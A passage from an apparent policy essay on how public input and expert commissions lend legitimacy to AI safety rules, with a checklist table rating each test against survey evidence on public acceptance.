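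The clearest example of public input changing a text came from a company. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. The next year Anthropic added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the written list it used to train its Claude 3 models. Readers can trace that principle to the public, but the company chose which one to adopt, and no law required it to adopt any.

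An assembly would help an expert commission most with questions the experts cannot settle. California could ask an assembly how much delay to medical research people would accept in return for a lower risk of losing control of AI. The expert panel would first explain what different caps might do, and would then have to respond in writing to the assembly's recommendation before legislators voted. This would add representation without asking residents to write test procedures. It might not make people outside the assembly more willing to accept the result, because most of them would never hear about the assembly.

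### A checklist for a commission's report

The tests below apply to any commission's report on AI safety. They draw on input legitimacy (people had a say), process legitimacy (the procedure was fair and open) and output legitimacy (the rule works). "No evidence" means that none of the surveys or cases above shows that meeting the test affects public acceptance, though there may be other good reasons for the test.

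| Test | Legitimacy | Evidence that it affects public acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Did people outside the field help choose the questions? | Input | **No evidence.** Engaged California's findings came after Newsom had set the panel's questions |
| Can readers trace a public recommendation to a change in the text? | Input | **No evidence.** Anthropic's principle on disability rights shows only that it is possible |
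| Did experts design the rule? | Process | Good, but not about AI: a 9-point gain in Bertsou's experiment |
| Did an elected body make the final decision? | Input | Mixed: no significant difference from an expert decision, except in Poland, where people preferred parliament, and on climate change, where they preferred experts |
| Are the authors independent of AI companies? | Process | Indirect: Verasight found distrust of rules that companies propose, but did not vary the author |
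| Does the report separate findings from value choices? | Process | **No evidence**, though it answers part of the democratic objection |
| Does the report print members' dissents? | Process | **No evidence** |
| Will independent experts test whether companies comply? | Output | Good for support: 72 percent in the Gallup survey and 89 percent in Verasight's. Untested for acceptance |
| Do people who wanted a different rule still accept this one? | All three | Weak: Vittori and co-authors found such an effect for ministers, not for commissions |
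| Has the rule prevented harm or exposed dangers early? | Output | **No evidence.** None of the surveys asked about a rule's results |
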